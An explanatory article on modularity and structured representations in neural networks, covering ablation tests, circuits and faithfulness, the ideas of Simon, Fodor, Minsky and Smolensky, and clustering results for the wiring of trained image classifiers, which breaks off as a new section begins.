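# Modular and Structured Representations in Neural Networks, and How They Can Be Inspected

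## What modular and structured mean in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units that turn numbers into other numbers. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a network's overall shape and its training procedure, which then sets the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. Because nobody sets those numbers by hand, a trained network comes with no description of how it works inside. Researchers who want one ask whether the network is modular, meaning that separable parts of it do separate jobs, and whether its internal states are structured, meaning that their arrangement matches the relations among the things they represent.

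### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit is the neuron, which only loosely resembles a brain cell. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With this function, weights of 2 and −1, and no constant, inputs of 3 and 4 give an output of 2, while inputs of 3 and 8 give 0. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A layer's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

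Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. An ordinary loss measures only errors in the outputs, so a network whose parts do separate jobs gets the same score as one with no clear division of labour if both give the same outputs.

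Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one fixed vector for each. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of "bank", which begins with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit; the two vectors grow apart as the layers add context. Attention heads bring that context in. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give other tokens and adds a weighted mixture of information from their positions. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, then applies the same small network to every position separately. Both kinds of component add their results to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

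h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The final state is therefore the starting vector plus what each component added. A researcher can examine each component's contribution separately, but the contributions are not independent, because later components take in what earlier ones added to the stream.

### Clustered, separable, understandable

A module is a part of a system that does a distinct job and whose components interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor's definition was much stricter.) The definition covers both function and connections, and in practice people also hope that a module will be understandable. These three properties are separate, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

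In a network with clustered wiring, neurons form groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity by connectivity alone. The usual measure, Q, compares the share of connections inside the groups with the share expected by chance. For two equal groups, Q ranges from 0 to 0.5.

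Functions in a network are separable if disabling the parts that serve one task leaves other tasks intact. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing or replacing a part's activity to see what the network can no longer do. They can set the activations to zero, to their average over many inputs, or to the values they take on a similar input with a different correct answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, mainly used the last method, pairing, for example, 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. When they ablated the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks from the same domain, such as formal or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

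A single result of this sort can mislead, because almost any damage may impair performance on a difficult task. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damaging part A impairs task A but not task B, and damaging part B impairs task B but not task A. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call it the gold standard in neuroscience. However, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, warn that experiments which damage one part at a time, including double dissociations, can give biased answers. If two parts can each do the same job, removing only one of them won't impair performance.

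*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding by what it lets someone do. A person understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This is a demanding standard, and labelling a part of the network ("this one handles arithmetic") does not meet it.

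A small invented network that controls a greenhouse shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. The network receives a temperature reading t and a moisture reading m, both whole numbers from 0 to 9, and must pass t to the heater control and m to the sprinkler control. All three claims are true in the tidiest version, where one hidden neuron holds t and connects only to the heater control, and another holds m and connects only to the sprinkler control.

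Now suppose the two hidden neurons hold t + m and t − m instead. Half their sum is t, which goes to the heater, and half their difference is m, which goes to the sprinkler. Each neuron connects to both readings and both devices, so there are no clusters, and silencing either neuron disrupts both devices. The two functions can still be separated. If both activations are replaced with their average, t, the heater still gets t but the sprinkler gets 0. If the average is subtracted from each activation instead, the heater gets 0 and the sprinkler still gets m. Together, these interventions show a double dissociation between two directions in activation space, even though neither neuron is dedicated to one device. If the two signals were spread over two thousand neurons, and a complicated learned formula replaced each reading, no person could follow the network, but both interventions would still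 work.

A network can have clustered wiring without having blocks that do separate jobs or activity that is easy to interpret. For example, a network could have two densely connected blocks of neurons that share inputs and outputs but have no connections between them. Each of the hundred possible pairs of readings is assigned an arbitrary number. Each block computes half of that number, and the output stage adds the halves and looks up the settings. A clustering program would find the two blocks at once. But silencing either block would halve the number, so the output stage would look up the wrong entry and usually get both devices' settings wrong. A person who didn't know the numbering also couldn't interpret either block's activity.

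A network can be easy to understand even if its hidden layer has no separate modules. Suppose a single hidden neuron stores two one-digit readings, t and m, as 10t + m, so that readings of 3 and 7 become 37. The heater control uses the tens digit, and the sprinkler control uses the units digit. The hidden layer cannot be divided into clusters because it has only one neuron, and silencing that neuron disables both devices.

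Trained networks show some of the same gaps. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) sorts the research into a structural family, which looks for modules in the weights, and a functional one, which looks for them in the activations, and describes the relation between the two as unclear. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested that relation with two groups of 100 neurons. Each group received its own picture of a handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The groups thus needed to exchange a single fact, odd or even. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that they allowed, which fixes the clustering at

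Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p).

At Q = 0.35, with roughly 18% of the cross-connections in place, the groups showed little or no specialisation in their own digits. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections in place. This toy model cannot show how often large networks behave the same way, but it does show that neurons can form a cluster without having their own job.

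Saha and colleagues found the gap that the sum-and-difference greenhouse illustrates. They trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each time step, on eleven small cognitive tasks, and scored how cleanly ablation could separate two of them. The score was 0.00 when they ablated individual neurons, but reached 0.47 when they ablated subspaces, which are sets of directions that need not line up with single neurons. Someone who checked only neurons would have concluded that the network had no modules for these tasks.

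### Modules by design and modules by training

Architectural modularity means the designer builds modules into the network before training. In a mixture of experts, for example, a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. Emergent modularity means modules form during training in a network that nobody divided in advance, as Han and colleagues report for language models.

Dividing a network into modules does not determine what each module learns. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which systems with well-specialised modules also performed well overall, but end-to-end training, where all the parts adjust together to improve the final output, was not enough to produce that specialisation. Transformers have a milder version of this problem. Sharkey and colleagues advise against treating a transformer's heads and layers as modules, even though they are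 separate pieces of the design, because single neurons and single heads both respond to several kinds of thing, and some representations seem to extend over more than one layer.

### Structured states and how neurons carry them

A representation is structured when the parts and relations of what it represents correspond to identifiable parts or geometry of the network's internal state. A network that tracks a position on a chessboard could encode the column along one direction of its activation space and the row along another, so that neighbouring squares have nearby vectors. A network that handles sentences could place its word vectors so that the distance between two words matches the number of branches between them in the grammatical tree. Either network might have no modules. Conversely, a network might have two fully separate modules that each store their contents under an arbitrary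 numbering, in which 3 and 4 stand for unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that break a state into a list of components, because the way those components are arranged relative to one another also seems to carry meaning.

Whether a network is modular or structured is a separate question from how many neurons represent each item. In local coding, one neuron represents one thing, as in the tidy greenhouse. In distributed coding, a pattern across many neurons represents it, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. The sum-and-difference greenhouse has both a distributed code and separable functions, a combination that Saha and colleagues insist on.

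A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect behaviour connected with each of them. "Unrelated" here means unrelated in human judgment, and Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. A popular explanation of such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is roughly a pattern of activation that goes with some concept and influences what the network does. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

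### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Even a network without clean modules may contain circuits. Researchers draw a circuit as a graph, where the nodes are components such as attention heads or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. Unlike a module, a circuit may share most of its parts with other circuits.

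A claim that a circuit explains a behaviour needs to be tested for faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation describes the computation the network really performs. In practice, researchers measure something easier. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the standard procedure, which is to run the circuit without the rest of the model and count it as faithful if its performance stays close to the full model's. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied this to the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. With 79 attention heads left running, and a reference value replacing every other head's output at the position where the model answers, the circuit kept about 60% of the margin on the task. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, which is also a mismatch because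 it means the heads outside the set lowered performance on balance. The results also depended heavily on the choice of reference value, so a faithfulness figure means little unless the report explains how the rest of the model was disabled.

A circuit can produce the same outputs as the full model without using the same method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model on a given input while computing a vastly different function on all other inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) adds that a faithful circuit need not be complete. For example, if either of two heads can produce the right answer, a circuit with only one of them will match the model perfectly but leave out half of the mechanism. Disabling the included head in both the model and the circuit reveals the omission, because only the model can still produce the right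 answer.

### Why inspection depends on the split

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as a cycle of breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. This saves labour only if the parts are fairly independent. If a system has ten parts with ten possible states each, and the parts do not interact, a researcher can learn the system from a hundred observations, ten for each part. If the effect of every part depends on the state of all the others, the researcher has ten billion combinations to consider. Real networks lie between these extremes. The more independent a network's parts are, the more likely a finding about one part is to hold when the rest of the network is doing something else.

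Whether a network looks modular depends on how it is divided as well as on the network itself. Dividing the sum-and-difference greenhouse network by neuron gives two parts that each affect both devices, so neither can be described without the other, but the same network separates into two trivial parts along the right two directions. If no division gives weakly interacting parts, a description of one part holds only under the conditions in which it was tested, and the network has to be understood as a whole.

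## Early ideas: near-decomposable systems, mental modules and societies of agents

People expected complicated systems to be made of separable parts long before anyone could train a large neural network. The main versions of this idea come from economics, philosophy and early AI research, and were mostly about organisms, firms and human minds. Each version still implies something about what researchers should find inside a trained network.

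### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) asked why so many complex systems, from cells to governments, are made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, answered with a parable. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and both often have to stop work to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rings, Hora loses only the subassembly in hand.

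If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, Tempus's chance of completing the 1,000 uninterrupted steps he needs is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten uninterrupted steps at a time, and his chance of completing them is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Each watch takes him 111 such assemblies: 100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself.

Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation gives about half that. If p is the chance of interruption at each step, the average number of steps it takes to get n in a row is

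((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

This comes to about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus. Hora needs 10.6 steps per assembly, or roughly 1,170 per watch, so the ratio is close to 2,000. Simon's figure is higher because he counted only five parts per attempt for Hora. A failed attempt takes about that many, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten.

Simon concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms, though he did not take the numbers seriously as biology either. He inferred that most of the complex systems that have had time to appear are hierarchies. He applied the same reasoning to problem solving, using a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test whole combinations will need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough, because the burglar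 can solve each dial separately.

### Near-decomposability

A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Simon concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, not on the details of what happens inside them.

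His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles in each. The table gives invented rates of heat flow per degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
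| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

If the cubicles start at 10, 30, 14 and 18 degrees, room A soon settles near 20 and room B near 16, each almost unaffected by the other room. Much later the whole building reaches 18. With these rates, differences within a room fade about 200 times as fast as the difference between the rooms. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest.

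The large numbers in the table form two blocks only because of how the rows and columns are ordered. Shuffling them would hide the blocks without changing the building, so anyone looking for subsystems has to find the right grouping first. Physical distance may be a poor guide to that grouping because, as Simon noted, nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions between distant points. He preferred to define subsystems by how strongly their parts interact.

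Only a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but Simon thought they were common in nature and society. He allowed for exceptions within them. For example, an economy splits fairly well into industries, but consumption has strong links to most of them, so economists have to treat it separately.

Simon also recognised that near-decomposable systems might seem more common than they are. He wrote that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not. Likewise, the parts of neural networks that researchers manage to explain may not be representative of the rest.

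### Fodor's modules

Simon's definition concerns how strongly parts interact. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor focused more on what information a part can use. He listed nine typical properties of a mental module, including speed, automatic operation and a fixed place in the brain. A module had to have most of them to some degree. Two of these properties matter most for neural networks.

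Domain specificity means that a system deals with only one kind of input or question. For example, a system for recognising speech sounds might not process the sound of a passing train. Informational encapsulation means that a system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor's standard example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, so knowing the true lengths does not correct what they see. A system can have one property without the other. An adviser who answers only questions about chess but may consult any book or person is domain-specific but not encapsulated.

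Fodor regarded encapsulation as the most important feature of modularity. A perceptual system that does not have to search through everything a person believes can work fast and can register things the person did not expect to see.

Fodor thought that perception and language processing were modular in this sense, but that central reasoning, by which he meant deciding what to believe and what to do, was not. He compared ordinary reasoning with science, where any fact may turn out to bear on any hypothesis. For example, the carbon in tree rings records past activity of the Sun, so evidence from wood can help answer a question in astronomy. Scientists also judge a hypothesis partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe, and by whether it makes their beliefs as a whole simpler. If everyday reasoning works the same way, no system confined to its own store of information could do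 it. Fodor therefore expected psychology to make progress on modules but very little on central reasoning.

This argument is weaker than it looks. It shows that any belief could matter to a decision, but a reasoner might still consult only a few each time, and people often overlook relevant facts that they know well. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later argued that much of reasoning also depends on specialised systems.

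### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, applied the idea of separate parts to the whole mind. *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes intelligence as the work of many small processes that he called agents, each too simple to have a mind of its own. A group of agents that together accomplish something is called an agency.

One of the book's main examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder turns on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End stops the work when the tower is high enough. Add uses Find, Get and Put, and Get relies on agents that control grasping and hand movement. Together, Builder and its subordinates form an agency that can build towers, although Builder alone is little more than a set of switches and the agents that control grasping contain no information about towers.

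The book explains memory with K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines". When someone solves a problem, a K-line connects to the agents active at that moment. Switching on the K-line later reactivates those agents and returns the mind to a similar state. Minsky compared this to repairing a bicycle with wet paint on your hands, which marks the tools you will need next time. A K-line attaches mostly to agents at a middle level of detail, so an old approach can come back without overriding what the person now sees.

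Minsky's essay *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991) deals largely with how agencies use one another. Minsky argued that specialised agencies develop their own internal representations, so one agency can't make much sense of another's inner workings. Each learns which effects it can get from the others. An agency that manages several specialists works from summaries of what they do, since the full details would overwhelm it. (Global workspace theory approaches the same problem through a shared channel.) Minsky inferred that a large system needs far fewer connections between agencies than within them. He expected "localized clumps of expertise", with dense wiring at the lowest levels and relatively sparse wiring higher up, but said his arguments only suggested this and did not prove it.

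The essay gives another reason for separation, taken from Minsky's work with the mathematician Seymour Papert. Suppose a network has to do two unrelated jobs at once. If both use the same neurons, the two patterns of activity will interact, and the result will be useful only in lucky cases. If each job has its own neurons, the jobs won't interfere, but each gets fewer resources, and further subdivision leaves each part with even fewer.

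Minsky considered opacity the most serious limitation of neural networks: the knowledge in a network's numerical weights "is not accessible outside that net", either to human observers or to other agencies in the same system. He attributed this to the knowledge being stored as numbers, and thought the problem got worse as representations became more distributed. In his account, other agencies get around it mainly by observing what a network does and forming a rough model of it, which can be useful even if it is wrong. Minsky thought that human introspection worked the same way and rarely gave people real insight into their own minds.

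He accepted opaque parts and expected incomprehensible representations at every level of the mind, because a typical agent uses others without any information about how they work. He worried about large uniform networks with no clear intermediate concepts. Without identifiable pieces, it is hard to assign credit for a success or to form new hypotheses, so he thought that such a network's learning would eventually slow down and that it would fail on problems beyond a certain complexity.

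### The systematicity argument

Minsky wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit expressions according to rules. Fodor saw a conflict between the two. In 1988 he and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the observation that abilities come in related groups. An English speaker who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. They called this property systematicity and extended it from language to thought, and even to animals. They were willing to bet that an animal that could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger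 than the triangle could also learn the reverse.

A constituent is a part of a representation that has a meaning of its own, as "John" has in "John loves the girl". If "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same constituents in different roles, then a mind that can think one can also think the other. A network with one neuron for each whole thought doesn't explain this, because having a neuron for the first thought implies nothing about having one for the second. Spreading each thought over a thousand neurons doesn't help if no part of the activity pattern has a meaning of its own.

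Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a possible solution, which was to represent "John loves Mary" as a set of features: John-subject, loves, Mary-object. But John-subject and John-object are then two different features that share a name on the researcher's diagram but nothing inside the network. Sets that represent two facts are also ambiguous, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, would remove this ambiguity, but the network would need about as many features as there are sentences.

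Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have constituents if someone used it to build a symbol-processing machine, but said that the symbols would then explain thought and the network would only be the hardware. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing the theory it was meant to replace. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that the attack wrongly assumed connectionists avoid structured representations, when many had tried to build them.

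### Tensor products: a worked example

The most precise reply came from Paul Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, who began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He split a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary fills the role of loved. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The resulting list of products is their tensor product, which mathematicians write with the symbol ⊗. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

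John loves Mary = John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved.

For example, suppose John is (3, 1), Mary is (1, 2), the lover role is (1, 1) and the loved role is (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because both sentences share it. Adding the two names would give (4, 3) for either sentence, so the sum couldn't distinguish them. Binding a name to a role gives four products, one for each of four neurons.

| Neuron | John as lover | Mary as loved | John loves Mary | Mary as lover | John as loved | Mary loves John |
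|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × −1 = −1 | 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × −1 = −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × −1 = −2 | −1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 |

The two sentences now have different vectors, (4, 2, 3, −1) and (4, −2, 3, 1). Averaging neurons 1 and 2, and then neurons 3 and 4, identifies the lover. For the first sentence this gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and (3, 1) is the vector for John. Taking half the difference within each pair identifies who is loved. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for Mary. For the second sentence, the same calculations give Mary as the lover and John as the loved. Both calculations are weighted sums, so a layer of neurons with fixed weights can carry them out.

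This works because the role vectors are at right angles. Multiplying the matching numbers of (1, 1) and (1, −1) and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0, so Mary's binding cancels when the lover is read out. John's binding comes out doubled, so the result is divided by two. Role vectors at other angles also allow exact readout, with different readout weights, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions that allows only two roles, so including the verb as a filler would take role vectors of three numbers.

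Every neuron here depends on both items, as in the greenhouse network that stored a sum and a difference, but fixed readouts can still recover each item perfectly from the whole pattern.

The method can require many neurons. Binding a filler of 100 numbers to a role of 10 takes 1,000 neurons, and putting one structure inside another multiplies the number again. Adding up bindings can also bring back the ambiguity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. If John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally, the sum of the four bindings is the same as if John loved Sally and Bill loved Mary. Smolensky noted an equivalent problem with two-letter strings: "ax" and "by" together contain the same bindings as "ay" and "bx". One remedy is to build a more specific role, such as the lover in the first clause, as a tensor product of "lover" and "first clause". Unlike the primitive features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised,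 this role has parts that other roles can share.

Smolensky had therefore shown that a distributed pattern can hold constituents in distinct roles, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had said nobody knew how to do without building in classical symbols. It is less clear whether he explained systematicity. Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the constituents of a tensor product are not really present in the pattern, and so cannot cause anything. The worked example counts against this objection, since fixed weights can recover the vector for John from the pattern and pass it to later layers. Their stronger objection was that networks need not be systematic. A designer can build a network that binds every name to both roles, but can just as easily build one that never binds Mary to the lover role. Systematicity is therefore the designer's choice, and the use of a network does not explain it. *On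 being systematically connectionist* (1994) still described it as generally unclear whether Smolensky's model and others like it met the challenge.

Smolensky designed such representations by hand. In 1990 he thought learning methods were too weak for networks to find them on their own. He also thought symbolic structures were a useful description of the information that a mind processes, while the processing itself consisted of many soft constraints acting in parallel. He therefore rejected both doing away with symbols and treating networks as mere hardware for running them.

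### What the ideas predict for a trained network

If Simon's account holds for a trained network, a table of how strongly each neuron affects every other should show dense blocks when its rows and columns are in the right order. A few summary numbers for each block should be enough to predict how it affects the others, just as one thermometer is enough for each room in Simon's example. A transformer would need the kind of exception that Simon made for consumption, because the residual stream links all its attention heads and feed-forward layers.

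The watchmaker parable gives little reason to expect such blocks, however. Tempus fails because each interruption destroys his unfinished work, but gradient descent changes all the weights together and can keep a small improvement whether or not it belongs to a self-contained part. Pressure towards modules would have to come from elsewhere, such as the task, a penalty on connections or the training procedure.

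Minsky's account also predicts clumps, with different kinds of representation in different clumps and narrow channels between them. Replacing an agency with another that has the same effects should leave the rest of the system working. If there are K-lines, activating a small group of neurons should restore a broad pattern of activity that was useful before. Researchers should also find it easier to locate boundaries than to explain what lies inside them. Minsky's pessimism about uniform networks has held up less well. Transformers stack many copies of the same kind of layer, and they parse sentences and write working programs. They are not quite the plain networks he criticised, though, because attention lets them fetch earlier items, and he had named poor short-term memory as a main weakness of such networks. The first mixtures of experts, in 1991, were closer to his own proposal.

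Fodor was writing about minds whose modules are largely inborn, so a network that starts from random weights tests his theory only loosely. Applied to networks, the theory suggests that systems near the input are encapsulated and that general reasoning has no clean divisions. Han and colleagues found that damage to a few neurons hurts one domain of tasks much more than others. This is some evidence against the second prediction, but it concerns only domain specificity. To test encapsulation, a researcher would have to supply relevant information from outside the domain and see whether the supposed module's output changes.

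Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument implies that a network without constituents will have arbitrary gaps in what it can do, such as answering questions about "John loves Mary" correctly but failing on "Mary loves John". A network without such gaps may still lack constituents, because it may have learned both cases separately if it was trained on enough text.

Tensor products give the most precise test, and researchers have since looked for them in trained networks. If a network uses them, one readout for the lover should work for every name, including names not used to find it. Subtracting the product for Mary as loved from the network's state and adding the one for Sally as loved should also make the network answer "Sally" when asked whom John loves.

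## Finding modules in the wiring of trained networks

Simon's table of heat flows showed two clear blocks because its rows and columns were already in the right order. A trained network's weights form a similar table, but with far more entries and no helpful order. Researchers looking for modules in the wiring therefore treat the network as a graph and use an algorithm to find the groups.

### From weights to clusters

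In the usual construction, every neuron, input and output is a node. Two neurons in neighbouring layers share an edge, whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a weight of −3 counts as much as a weight of 3. The graph depends only on the weights, so building it requires no data. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, each node is instead one filter's whole output, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute weights between two of these nodes.

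A good grouping leaves little edge strength between groups. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this for groups X₁ to Xₖ:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ).

Here W(X) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), adds up the edge strengths of every neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. Dividing by the volume stops the measure from favouring tiny groups that have few edges to cut. (The standard definition halves the total.)

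Suppose neurons a and c are in one layer and b and d are in the next. The edges are a–b with strength 4, b–c with strength 1 and c–d with strength 4, and the weight between a and d is zero. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, only the edge b–c crosses between them. Each group has a volume of 4 + 5 = 9, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If the groups are the two layers, {a, c} and {b, d}, every edge crosses, and the n-cut is 9/9 + 9/9 = 2, the highest possible value for two groups. Layers are the worst possible modules by this measure because neurons in the same layer have no direct connections.

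The n-cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of a group's edge strength that crosses its boundary. In the example, this share is 11% for the good split and 100% for the bad one.

No one can check every grouping of a thousand neurons, so researchers use an approximate method called spectral clustering. It gives each neuron a few coordinates, with similar coordinates for strongly connected neurons, and then groups the neurons that lie close together. To find k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, where A is the table of edge strengths and D lists each neuron's total edge strength along its diagonal. Each eigenvector gives every neuron one coordinate.

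In the four-neuron example, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it cannot separate them into groups. The second gives 1 to a, 0.8 to b, −0.8 to c and −1 to d. For every neuron, the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers is 0.8 times its own. For b, that average is (4 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8))/5 = 0.64 = 0.8 × 0.8. The wide gap between 0.8 and −0.8 separates {a, b} from {c, d}.

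### Shuffled networks as a baseline

A low n-cut does not prove that training organised the weights. Any unevenness among weights creates some clusters by chance. Pruning, which deletes a network's weakest connections, also makes the graph easier to cut.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) distinguish two measures in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. Absolute clusterability is the network's n-cut, where lower means more clusterable. Relative clusterability compares that n-cut with those of copies of the network in which the weights within each layer, including zeros, have been randomly shuffled.

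The small example shows how far absolute and relative clusterability can differ. Its four weights (4, 4, 1 and 0) can be arranged in 12 ways. In four of these, including the original, the two strong weights share no neuron, and the best split scores 0.22. In the other eight they share one, and the best split scores 1. The original is highly clusterable in absolute terms, but its relative clusterability is unremarkable because a third of all arrangements have the same score.

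### Results for image classifiers

The same researchers had published the founding results a year earlier, in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They pruned 90% of the weights, split each network into four groups, and compared it with 320 shuffled copies.

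Every Fashion-MNIST network was more clusterable than all 320 of its copies, as were 7 of the 10 MNIST networks. Only 1 of the 10 CIFAR-10 networks was, and 5 were less clusterable than every one of their copies. The CIFAR-10 networks' low accuracy (about 42%) does not explain this result. With dropout, which silences random neurons during training, accuracy stayed the same, but 9 of the 10 networks were more clusterable than all their copies.

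Even where the results were statistically clear, the differences were small. The Fashion-MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 1.88, against 1.99 for their shuffled copies. This means that roughly 47% of a group's edge strength crossed its boundary, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies and about 60% in untrained networks. The researchers called the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and researchers in 2025 likewise found that clusters remain enmeshed after ordinary training.

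The researchers also trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were generally about as clusterable as their shuffled copies. But when the training set was small enough to memorise, each of the ten networks that memorised it was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was the same as that of the Fashion-MNIST networks. Random labels have no sub-tasks, so a network can become relatively clusterable without dividing a problem into meaningful parts.

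The 2021 paper extended the tests to larger networks, using 12 groups. All six ImageNet classifiers it examined, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs, were relatively clusterable. Results for mid-sized convolutional networks were less consistent. Those trained on CIFAR-10 usually passed only if their training had included both dropout and pruning. Penalties on large weights had erratic effects. They sometimes left a few neurons almost disconnected from the rest, which brought the n-cut near zero, and the researchers discarded those networks and trained new ones. The number of groups also mattered, since no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network was significantly clusterable with only two.

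Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with separable parts produces clusters. They put two digits side by side in one image. In one version the digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other the digits were independent, and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so processing the two halves separately could help. Networks trained on the second version were more clusterable than those trained on the first when measured relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms.

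### Whether the clusters have jobs

A cluster in the wiring need not have a function of its own, as Béna and Goodman's two groups of neurons showed.

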